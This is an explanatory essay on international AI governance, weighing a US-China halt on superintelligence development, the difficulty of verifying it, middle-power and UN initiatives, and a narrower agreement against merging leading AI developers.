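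Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also moved in this direction since AI 2027. In their scenario AI 2040: Plan A, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI and verify that each complies. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, reports that superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on controlling it and spreading its power.

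A halt removes the threat of domination by a rival's superintelligence. If neither country can approach superintelligence, neither has to merge its companies to protect itself, and pooling chips brings little benefit when nobody may use them for a larger training run. But a halt would also long delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades to learn enough to resume safely.

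Verification is the obvious difficulty, and it gets harder the less time cheating takes. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project. A project that needs three years has a 0.8 per cent chance of escaping them, but one that needs only one year has a 20 per cent chance. Better algorithms would shorten the time needed and reduce the number of chips to hide. Inspectors would also have to watch for legal preparations such as mergers, because a country that had already pooled its chips and researchers could restart faster than one whose companies were still separate. If a halt permitted mergers, both governments might fear a sudden race.

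Few countries could halt AI development. A policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said that if Carney called for a pause, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked the UN's members to consider a new institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

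Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI safety, although "joint guardrails" fall far short of inspections in data centres. A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. Each government could promise not to merge its leading developers, and could let the other check where its largest groups of chips were and who used them. Unlike the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan, neither would have to give up work already under way. The two countries would still compete, and their companies might still build something dangerous, but neither government would have to centralise just because it feared that the other was doing so in secret.
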